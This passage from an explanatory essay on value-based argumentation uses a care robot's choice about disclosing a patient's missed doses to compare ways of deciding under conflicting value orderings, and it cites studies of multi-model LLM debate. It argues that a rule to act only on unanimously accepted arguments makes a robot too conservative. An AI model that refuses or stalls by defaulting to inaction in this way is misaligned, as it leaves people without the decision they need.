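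For other frameworks, the paper proposes fixing in advance both the framework and a method of choosing one ordering for each person's defeats. The result then depends only on the defeats people report. The paper claims that the combined method inherits unanimity, anonymity and independence from any rule for combining orderings that has them. Anonymity also requires that the same defeats always lead to the same choice of ordering, whoever reports them. Otherwise two people could change the outcome by swapping views. Even then, fixing the choice in advance makes it consistent but still arbitrary, and the second expert could fairly complain about that.

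### Explaining several people's defeats at once

So far we have assumed that everyone shares a known framework. If we know only the defeats that each person reports, we must first check whether a shared framework could have produced them. In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) call a collection of reports rationalisable if one set of attacks, one assignment of values to arguments and one ordering of the values for each person would produce exactly those reports. An ordering may rank some values equally or leave them unranked relative to each other.

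One person's reported defeats can always be explained by a set of attacks and that person's value preferences, because we can treat the reported defeats as the attacks and assume that the person has no preferences. Two people's reports may be impossible to explain with the same set of attacks. For example, if one person reports a cycle of three defeats and the other reports no defeats among the same arguments, the second person would have to prefer the target's value to the attacker's in every attack of the cycle. This is impossible because preferences cannot be circular.

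If the attacks and value labels are known, Airiau and colleagues' test has three conditions:

- The person reports only defeats that are also attacks in the framework.
- The preferences needed to make the unreported attacks fail do not form a cycle.
- Neither those preferences nor any that follow from them would make a reported defeat fail.

The majority's defeats in the running case violate the third condition because of *d*'s attack on *t*. They pass if the value labels are not fixed, because we can then give *d* its own value and leave that value unranked, so that *c*'s attack on *d* and *d*'s attack on *t* both succeed. This explains the majority's defeats as the view of a single person with four values, although no such person exists. An explanation with unrestricted labels is therefore weak evidence about what anyone thinks.

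If the attacks are also unknown, one can treat every defeat that at least one person reports as an attack. Leaving out any of these attacks would make someone's report impossible, and adding others never makes the reports easier to explain. In the running example, the defeats that the three people report cover all five attacks. One can then test each person's report separately in polynomial time.

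The test becomes harder if there is a limit on the number of values, which one might impose to get a simpler explanation.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| No limit on values; attacks, labels or both may be fixed | Polynomial |
| Any limit, one person who compares every pair of values | Polynomial |
| At most two values, everyone reports on the same arguments | Polynomial |
| A limit that is a fixed number below the number of arguments | Polynomial |
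| A limit of three or more, people may report on different arguments | NP-complete |

Airiau and colleagues prove the last result using graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours. They turn points into arguments and links into attacks. For each pair of arguments, they add a person who knows only those two and reports no defeat between them. If one argument attacks the other, that person must rank the two arguments' values differently, so the arguments cannot share a value. An explanation with k values then corresponds to a colouring with k colours. They leave open how hard the test is with two values when people know different arguments, and with three or more values when everyone knows the same arguments.

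People may omit an argument because they have never heard it or because they regard its value as taboo. The reason affects how many values are needed to explain their reports. Airiau and colleagues find that two values are enough to explain one set of three reports from earlier work if people didn't know the missing arguments, but at least five are needed if each person refuses to mention certain values.

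In an earlier paper with the same title, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2016) suggest running the test before combining anything. If the reports have an explanation, one can infer the orderings and combine them, for instance with the Kemeny rule. If they have none, the people probably disagree about something other than the ranking, such as what an argument means or which value it serves, and a vote on values would not address that disagreement. Suppose the doctor says that *t* defeats *s*, the patient says that *s* defeats *t*, and a nurse says that neither defeats the other. No ordering allows the nurse's answer if both attacks exist, so the right response is to ask the nurse whether telling and keeping silent conflict.

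### Gaining from a false ranking

People who know how the hospital will combine their rankings may have a reason to lie about them. Lisowski defines manipulation as submitting an insincere ranking to get a preferred decision. He assumes that one argument decides the matter and that each person cares only whether the group's verdict on that argument matches their own.

In the earlier case where the ethicist ranks A > P > H, majority voting on values produces silence. The doctor, who ranks H > P > A, wants the robot to speak and can get this result by overstating how much they value the patient's agreement. If the doctor claims to rank H > A > P, a majority now prefers autonomy to privacy, and the collective ordering becomes A > P > H. Under that ordering, *c* defeats *s* and the group accepts *t*.

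The same lie works in a vote on defeats, where the doctor would claim that *c* defeats *s*. No such lie helps in a majority vote on *t* alone, because if someone who accepts *t* votes against it, *t* can only become less likely to win. This favours voting on the conclusion, although the hospital then gives up the shared reason.

Lisowski reports that most intuitive rules for combining orderings are generally open to manipulation, although in some frameworks no lie can succeed. He adds that it is easy to make a successful lie computationally hard to find, but this offers little protection when there are only three values. Collecting the rankings before anyone sees the others' would probably protect better, because the doctor needs to know roughly what the patient and the ethicist will say in order to lie successfully.

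He also studies a single decision-maker who wants to justify a decision that their own ranking does not support, and looks for the nearest ranking that does. For example, a hospital manager who ranks P > A > H but wants the robot to speak only needs to swap privacy and autonomy.

### Degrees of agreement

A group may not need full agreement before it goes ahead. *Disagree and Commit* measures how close a group comes to full agreement on a topic, which is the set of arguments that people want to agree on. A person's satisfaction with a proposed set is the share of topic arguments that the proposal and the person's extension, a set of arguments they accept, either both include or both leave out. If a person has several extensions, the measure uses the one closest to the proposal.

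The group's agreement is the best score that any proposal can achieve, and the paper defines it in three ways. In minimal agreement, a proposal's score is the score it gets from the least satisfied person. In mean and median agreement, it is the mean or median of everyone's scores. The table shows all three measures for the patient, the doctor and the ethicist, with their original rankings and all four arguments as the topic.

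| Proposal | Patient | Doctor | Ethicist | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*c*, *t*} | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |
| {*c*, *s*} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| {*c*} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| {*c*, *s*, *t*} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

No other proposal scores higher in any of the last three columns, so minimal agreement is 3/4, mean agreement is 5/6 and median agreement is 1. The median does not reflect the patient's judgment, although it is the patient's secret that is at stake. Minimal agreement does reflect it, but the proposals that achieve it don't help the robot choose, because one supports neither action and the other supports both. Whether the robot may act on any combined result is a separate question.

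The scores also depend on which arguments the topic includes. Everyone accepts *c* and rejects *d* under any ordering, so including these two arguments raises both scores. If the topic is only *s* and *t*, minimal agreement falls to 1/2 and mean agreement to 2/3. A hospital could therefore report higher agreement by adding more arguments that everyone judges the same way.

*Disagree and Commit* also measures how much each value contributes to disagreement, by comparing the group's score with the score it would have without that value. In the paper's example, four arguments each have their own value and three agents each hold a single preference. Minimal agreement is 1/2, and it rises to 3/4 without one of the values, so that value has an impact of −1/4. Dropping every preference that involves the value, while keeping the arguments, gives the same result.

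In the running case, this calculation gives privacy, health and autonomy the same impact, −1/4, because dropping the preferences that involve any one of them raises minimal agreement from 3/4 to 1. The patient accepts *s* only by ranking privacy above both of the others, so removing any of the three values removes a preference the patient needs to defend silence. With health removed, the patient has two extensions, {*c*, *s*} and {*c*, *t*}, and counts as fully satisfied with the second. That is generous, since a patient who finds both positions tenable has not agreed to let the robot speak.

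## Acting when no argument is accepted under every value ordering

In the running case, the patient's agreement at admission answers both objections to telling the doctor. Suppose now that the patient has neither agreed to disclosure nor asked for secrecy, so *c* and *d* disappear. The robot has three options, one of which is new.

| Argument | Value | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | H | Tell the doctor: missed doses are dangerous |
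| *s* | P | Say nothing to anyone: it is the patient's private matter |
| *r* | A | Ask the patient to report it: the decision is theirs |

The robot can take only one of these courses tonight, so each argument attacks the other two. The argument for the value an audience ranks first defeats the other two, and neither defeats it. The order of the remaining values doesn't affect which argument is accepted, so each argument is accepted under two of the six orderings.

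It is common for no argument to be accepted under every value ordering. This happens whenever the options exclude one another, each promotes a different value, and no other arguments bear on the choice. For any option, some audience ranks a rival's value first and therefore rejects that option. With five such options, each is accepted under only the 24 of 120 orderings that rank its value first.

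Further arguments can produce unanimity only if they attack each rival option by appealing to the value that option promotes. Someone who wants the robot to tell the doctor would need to show that silence is bad for privacy and that asking the patient is bad for autonomy. People rarely have such an argument against every rival.

### Acting only on what every ordering accepts

If a cautious designer told the robot to act only on objectively accepted arguments, the robot would wait and say nothing, which is what *s* recommends. The arguments *s*, *t* and *r* are each rejected under four of the six orderings, so the rule would select one of three equally contested options without a reason for preferring it.

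The rule also does badly in the original case. The only objectively accepted argument there is *c*, the patient's agreement, which doesn't by itself call for any action. The robot would keep silent even though *t* is accepted under four of the six orderings.

What counts as waiting also depends on the robot's design. If the robot sends the doctor a record of doses every night, doing nothing lets the record go out, so the same rule leads to disclosure.

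Marcos-Vidal and colleagues similarly criticise a framework in which each agent evaluates the arguments separately and the group accepts only what every agent accepts. They call this "often too conservative" for moral decisions. In their example, a self-driving car must either run over a pedestrian or turn and scratch its paintwork. The pedestrian has a far stronger objection than the car's owner, but the arguments that both accept may support neither action. If the car goes straight by default, it would then kill the pedestrian.

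Many people think that an agent is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. This gives the robot a reason for caution, because if telling the doctor harms the patient, the robot has caused that harm. But this is also a moral view, so it should enter the framework as an argument with a value, which lets people attack it or rank another value above its own.

Modellers can easily leave out an argument for doing nothing. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's speed-camera example, the government does nothing under one value ordering because objections about cost and privacy defeat every argument for acting. Their model contains no argument for doing nothing, so inaction is the default whenever the other arguments are defeated, and nobody has to defend it. Here, silence has its own argument, which can also be defeated.

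If an option is accepted under every value ordering, that is a good reason to take it. But unanimity isn't necessary, because the robot will do something whether or not anyone agrees.

### Eight ways to decide

The table lists eight policies for the three-option case.

| Policy | What it needs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordering of the user, owner or law | Somebody with the authority to rank the values | Depends on whose ordering it is |
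| Ask which value comes first | One honest answer | Whatever the answer supports |
| Restrict the orderings | A reason to exclude some | If A ranks above P, tells or asks |
| Count or weight the orderings | Weights, or a reason to treat orderings equally | Three-way tie if they count equally |
| Combine several people's rankings | Their rankings and a rule | Three-way tie for the patient, doctor and ethicist |
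| Look for a new option | Time and imagination | Perhaps reminds the patient |
| Defer to a person | Somebody available and entitled to decide | Depends on the person |
| Choose the most reversible option | A forecast of what each option would change | Depends on which harm one counts |

None of them works everywhere, and some are worse than they look.

### Using somebody's ordering

Once the robot has a value ordering, it can decide what to do and report whose values it followed. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that software agents need orderings because fixed rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. For example, bollards that keep cars out of a park also keep out an ambulance when somebody has a heart attack there. An agent that reasons from values can break a rule when following it would defeat the rule's purpose, but only if it ranks the values acceptably.

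They suggest taking the value ordering from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which people wrote to recommend one value over another. They expect several acceptable orderings to remain. They say that choosing one for every agent would "impose the designer's view as to what is moral", and that a society might benefit from agents with different orderings. That may be right for a large group of robots, but it doesn't settle which ordering a single robot should use when caring for a patient.

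Bench-Capon and Modgil treat an agent as a proxy that carries the values of the person it represents. It isn't obvious who that person is for a care robot, since the hospital owns it, the doctor relies on it and the patient has to live with it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that the values of designers and owners may be overrepresented compared with those of users, who have less power. That is a reason to be suspicious of the owner's value ordering when the owner also configures the robot.

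The patient has the best claim here, because both the secret and the health at risk are theirs. The claim weakens if other people are in danger, for instance because the patient has untreated tuberculosis. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention the principle that people should not rank their own lesser values above more important values that concern others. This rules out protecting the patient's privacy at the cost of a visitor's life, but it does not apply to a patient who risks only their own life.

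Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, looks for something less subjective than a ranking of values. He uses Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food and sleep first, then safety, then friendship, then esteem and self-fulfilment. Health would come near the start. Independence is among the esteem needs, and privacy does not appear. A robot that followed the hierarchy would therefore tell the doctor.

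It would also override every patient who risks their health for something less basic, which seems far too strong. Bench-Capon himself recalls that Achilles chose glory and an early death over a long, obscure life, and that nobody thought the worse of him. He worries that allowing such choices would make ethics relative to individual preferences, but that relativity seems right for a decision that mainly affects the person making it.

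### Asking which value comes first

In the three-option case only the top value matters, so asking the patient which value they rank highest could settle what to do. Asking takes little effort and respects the patient, but it is hard to decide when to ask.

If the robot asks the patient tonight to rank health, privacy and autonomy, it has to explain why, which means raising the missed doses. That goes against *s* and comes close to *r*. If it asks at admission, the patient has to rank the values without a particular decision in mind, which Bench-Capon and colleagues doubt that anyone can do. A new patient who puts health first may feel differently once the tablets make them sick.

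A better question to ask at admission is whom the robot may tell if the patient misses doses. People find it easier to decide about a concrete situation than to rank abstractions. The answer also changes the framework, because the hospital has *c* again if the patient lets the robot tell the doctor, and an argument like *d* if the patient refuses. Much of the difficulty in the three-option case arises because nobody asked the patient this question.

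### Restricting, counting and weighting

Suppose the hospital has good grounds for ranking autonomy above privacy. Of the three orderings that remain, *t* is accepted under one, *r* under two and *s* under none, so the restriction rules out silence but leaves both other options open. In the original case, the same preference was enough to make *t* objectively accepted. Here, the hospital could make one argument objectively accepted only by ranking one value above both others, which amounts to choosing the option directly.

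Two orderings now support asking the patient and one supports telling the doctor, but this difference results from the restriction rather than any new evidence about what matters. Before the restriction, each option had two supporting orderings. Ranking A above P happened to remove both of the orderings that supported silence and one of those that supported telling the doctor.

Counting becomes more meaningful if the orderings have weights. These could be the share of patients who hold each ordering, or the probability that each ordering is correct. The second reading belongs to the philosophical study of moral uncertainty, which is about how to act without knowing which moral view is right. A simple answer is to follow the most probable view. Another is to score the options under each view and choose the option with the highest expected score.

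The two can disagree. The numbers below are invented.

| View | Probability | Tell the doctor | Keep silent | Ask the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health first | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Privacy first | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Autonomy first | 0.30 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected score | | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

An agent who follows the most probable view tells the doctor, although that option ranks last under the other views, which have a combined probability of 0.55. Asking the patient has the highest expected score and is tolerable under every view.

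The framework has a serious limitation when it is used to choose between compromises. Each argument is labelled with the value it promotes, but neither the label nor the ordering of values records how well an option does by the other values. If telling the doctor became impossible, an audience with the ordering H > P > A would accept silence, because privacy is next on its list. Yet somebody who cares most about health would surely prefer asking the patient to doing nothing.

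Choosing by expected score also has a problem, because whoever sets the scale for each view's scores can decide the outcome. The value orderings don't determine how ten points of health compare with ten points of privacy. Suppose someone insists that the health-first scores are too low, because lives are at stake, and triples all three. Each view's ranking of the options stays the same, but the expected scores become 13.5 for telling the doctor, 4.0 for silence and 12.6 for asking, so the robot tells the doctor.

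### Combining the patient, the doctor and the ethicist

The hospital could instead go back to the three people it consulted, who rank P > A > H, H > P > A and A > H > P. Each person now accepts a different option, and the Borda rule still gives a tie.

Voting on defeats fails here, although it gave an answer in the original case. Majorities think that *t* defeats *s*, that *s* defeats *r*, and that *r* defeats *t*. These defeats form a cycle, so the group accepts no argument, even though each member had a clear view. The hospital needs a tie-break, which then determines the decision. Drawing lots would be even-handed between the values but hard to explain to the patient afterwards.

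In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez (2026) presents a method that produces several agreements for different parts of a group, instead of requiring one for the whole group. People state their value systems and how far they are willing to concede. He applied the method to data from a European values survey and from a Participatory Value Evaluation, and compared the results with those of existing aggregation methods.

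This sort of pluralism suits decisions that can differ from person to person. A hospital could offer one robot setting to patients who put health first and another to those who put privacy first. But pluralism can't settle a dispute between people who must live with the same decision, such as whether the doctor learns about the missed doses.

### Finding another option

There are usually more than three options, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions can help the designer find others. Several of them are about whether a different action would have the same consequences, reach the same goal or promote the same value. For *t*, the designer would ask whether anything short of telling the doctor would get the doses taken.

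Suppose the robot could privately remind the patient at each dose. Two arguments support this:

- *m1* (privacy): nobody else learns about the missed doses, so the matter stays as private as it would under silence.
- *m2* (autonomy): the patient can refuse the dose and doesn't have to report anything to anyone.

Both *m1* and *m2* attack *t*, *s* and *r*, which recommend other actions. In return, *t* attacks both, *s* attacks *m2*, and *r* attacks *m1*. But *s* does not attack *m1*, because a reminder discloses nothing, and *r* does not attack *m2*, because a reminder leaves the patient at least as free as a request to report does.

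If an audience ranks privacy first, *m1* defeats all three older arguments and protects *m2*. If it ranks autonomy first, *m2* defeats the same three and protects *m1*. If it ranks health first, *t* defeats everything else. Reminding is therefore accepted under four orderings and telling the doctor under two, while silence and asking become indefensible. Before reminding was added, the three older options were tied.

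For reminders to be accepted under the remaining two orderings, the robot would need a health argument that defeats *t*, such as good evidence that reminders work as well as a doctor's intervention. So a new option is accepted under every ordering only if it serves each value at least as well as the best existing option for that value. Few options do, and reminders may not work at all if the patient is skipping doses on purpose.

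The lead also depends on who listed the reasons. People who like an option can always find a reason for it under another value, and each extra label can bring in more orderings. Someone other than the proposer should check the labels and whether the missing replies (here, from *s* to *m1* and from *r* to *m2*) are really missing.

### Deferring to a person and keeping options open

When in doubt, the robot could ask a human to decide. The human can be held responsible for the decision and may know something the robot doesn't, such as that the doctor stopped the prescription last week.

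But in this case, the choice of person nearly determines the outcome. Deferring to the doctor reveals the secret to the doctor, while deferring to the patient means raising the matter with them, much as *r* recommends. Deferring to a nurse or a manager also reveals the secret. An ethics officer could decide from an anonymous description, though on a small ward the description may be enough to identify the patient. The hospital therefore has to choose the person in advance, and that choice partly determines which value is favored. It also has to specify what the robot does when nobody answers.

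A robot that chooses the most reversible option may still have to weigh privacy against health. Silence keeps the privacy choice open, because the robot can speak tomorrow, whereas the doctor can't unlearn what it says. But if the drug prevents seizures, a night without it may do damage that no later disclosure will repair. If it lowers cholesterol, one missed dose hardly matters. Asking the patient can also have a lasting effect, because a patient who knows that the robot is counting the tablets may start hiding them.

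One can't say which option is most reversible without saying which losses matter. Choosing the most reversible option works best as a way to delay a decision when the stakes are low. For a cholesterol drug, the robot might remind the patient for a week and then reconsider on a date fixed in advance, so that the delay does not become permanent silence.

### Comparing the strongest personal reasons

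The contractualist framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues avoids ranking values for everybody. It compares how strongly a proposed action affects each person, using only objections that meet Scanlon's conditions. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each person and each value, record a weight for how strongly the person thinks the matter promotes or violates that value.
2. Discard the weights that fall below a threshold.
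3. Turn each remaining reason into an argument for or against the action, provided that the facts make it a legitimate reason for that person.
4. Where two arguments conflict, let the one with the greater weight defeat the other.

Weights are never added together, so one person's reason of weight 3 defeats opposing reasons of weight 2 held by ten people.

Their worked example is close to the robot's problem. A household agent knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3. The partner gives autonomy a weight of 2, because knowing would help them make better-informed choices. The partner also gives privacy a weight of 1, but this is below the threshold of 2 and doesn't count. The smoker's autonomy has a weight of 2 but produces no argument, because the rule about autonomy applies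 only to whoever receives the information. The smoker's privacy therefore outweighs the partner's autonomy, and the agent does not disclose the smoking.

If the smoker had consented, an exception would cancel the privacy argument whatever its weight, and the agent would disclose. In value-based argumentation, by contrast, an audience can override consent. In the original running case, an audience that puts privacy first acknowledges the patient's agreement but overrides it. The contractualist rules don't allow this, which seems right when the privacy belongs to the person who agreed.

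The framework also changes who may make the argument from health. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that nobody can object to an action merely because it harms someone else, so the doctor can't argue for disclosure on the ground that missed doses endanger the patient. The doctor could still object on their own behalf, for instance because they would be prescribing on false information. But the danger to the patient has to count as the patient's reason, with the weight the patient gives health. If the patient gives privacy a weight of 3, the robot says nothing when they give health 2 and tells the doctor when they give it 4.

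This supports using the patient's ordering when only the patient is at risk, and it explains why others have a say when they are at risk themselves. It is a better way to decide whose values count than a majority vote.

Most of the difficulties concern the weights. Comparing the smoker's 3 with the partner's 2 assumes that both people share a scale, which an ordering of values doesn't require. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context, which may reintroduce the designer's view. People who supply their own weights can exaggerate them. Equal weights produce no verdict because each argument defeats the other, and ties will be common on a scale of a few whole numbers.

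The framework also evaluates each action separately, so it could permit telling the doctor and permit asking the patient without determining which the robot should do. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out sequences of decisions and the exchanges of a real negotiation, and that they link the greater weight only informally to what a person could reasonably reject. The framework also does not add weights up, which is hard to accept in extreme cases where thousands of people with fairly strong reasons lose to one person whose reason is slightly stronger.

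### Letting language models reach a consensus

A designer who has no value ordering might have several language models discuss the case and act on whatever they agree on. Recent evidence suggests that their agreement can depend on how the discussion is run.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to agree on who was at fault, choosing from five verdicts. Their instructions were to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach consensus.

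In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. In the other, they answered in turn, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before answering.

| Result | Answering at the same time | Answering in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT agree in round one | 66.1% | Nearly 90% if Claude speaks first, 40% if GPT does |
| No agreement after four rounds | 9.4% to 17.4%, depending on the pair | Almost never, with all three models |

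In the first format, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in only 3.1 per cent of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6 per cent against Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was the most influenced by the others' verdicts. In a statistical model of the debates, each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict were multiplied by about nine. For Claude the figure was about one, meaning no effect.

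The order of speaking affected the verdicts as well as the speed of agreement. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, over 70 per cent of the dilemmas ended with a verdict that the person was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude went second. Merely expecting a debate changed Gemini's verdicts. It found the person not at fault in about 27 per cent of dilemmas when it worked alone and about 51 per cent in the opening round of a debate, before it had read any other answers.

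The models also cited more of the same values once they agreed. This could mean that one had persuaded the other, or that one switched sides first and then adopted the reasons that fit its new position. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and newer models have replaced all three, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The models also judged blame rather than choosing an action. Still, the finding is enough to show that a single debate isn't evidence that everyone could accept its result. If the robot's designer assigns three models to argue for health, privacy and autonomy, the designer should run the discussion in every order, and with simultaneous answers, before relying on it. If the recommendation changes with the speaking order, that order is acting as a tie-break.

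### What has been tried in working agents

Most of these proposals have had little testing in agents that act. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues offer a worked example and cite one earlier attempt to implement contractualism in an artificial agent. Bench-Capon and Modgil work through the example of a driver who must cross into the wrong lane to pass an obstacle. Hernández-Sánchez's method has run on real survey data, which tests whether it finds agreements but not what happens when an agent acts on them. The debating models were real systems, but their verdicts had no practical consequences.

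Agents with value orderings have been studied the longest. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe software that lets these agents hold persuasion and deliberation dialogues. They also report a comparison with human behaviour in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, can refuse, leaving both with nothing. About half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent of the sum, although a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

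Anthropologists had run the game in 15 small-scale societies and found average offers between 26 and 58 per cent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave simulated players one of three sets of value preferences, to represent societies that live by cooperation, by trade or in relative isolation. The simulated offers and refusals were very close to the observed ones. The idea that ways of life explain the differences came from the same 15 societies, so this match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new societies would be.

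This evidence suggests that value orderings can describe how people behave, but the hospital wants to know how a robot should behave when people's orderings conflict. A hospital could begin to find out with a simple experiment, running several of the eight policies on past cases without letting the robot act and asking patients and staff which results and reasons they find acceptable.

### What to log and whom to tell

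Any policy the robot follows will disadvantage someone, who may want to know why. Liao (2019) proposes in *Argumentation-based justification and explanation in AI ethics* that an agent justify an action by constructing the arguments for each available action and comparing them. The record should therefore include the options the robot did not take, including doing nothing.

Suppose the patient said at admission that decisions about treatment should be theirs, and the hospital's policy is to follow the patient's ranking. The entry might look like this:

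| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts relied on | Two evening doses not taken; no sign that the doctor cancelled them |
| Options | Tell the doctor, say nothing, ask the patient to report it |
| Support | Each option accepted under two of six orderings; none excluded |
| Policy, and who chose it | Follow the patient's ranking; hospital ethics committee |
| Ranking used, and its source | Autonomy first; patient's statement at admission |
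| Action | Asked the patient to report it |
| What would have changed the action | Health first: tell the doctor. Privacy first: say nothing |
| Next review | After the next missed dose, or in 24 hours |

The line on support keeps the robot from presenting a contested choice as obvious. The line on what would have changed the action lets the patient make a specific objection, that the robot misread their ranking.

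The record should also show what the robot overrode, but the three arguments are not enough for that. If health comes first, *t* defeats *s*, and no accepted argument serves privacy. The designer can fix this by adding a separate argument, *e*, that telling the doctor exposes a private matter. It serves privacy and attacks *t*, and nothing attacks it. Adding *e* does not change the action chosen under any ordering, but a health-first audience now accepts {*t*, *e*}. The robot acts on *t*, the effective argument, and can truthfully tell the patient that it considered the loss of privacy and went ahead anyway.

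If the robot decides to keep silent but logs its reasons in a file that the doctor reads every morning, the log discloses the secret to the doctor. Even a note that the robot is withholding something gives most of the secret away. The full entry should go where the patient and an independent reviewer can see it, and the hospital should tell patients at admission that the robot keeps such entries and who can open them.

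Hospital managers need less detail about each patient and more about the overall pattern, including how often no option had unanimous support, which policy settled those cases and which value prevailed. If the robot says nothing in nine out of ten such cases, its default is probably deciding them, and the managers should either defend that default openly or change it.
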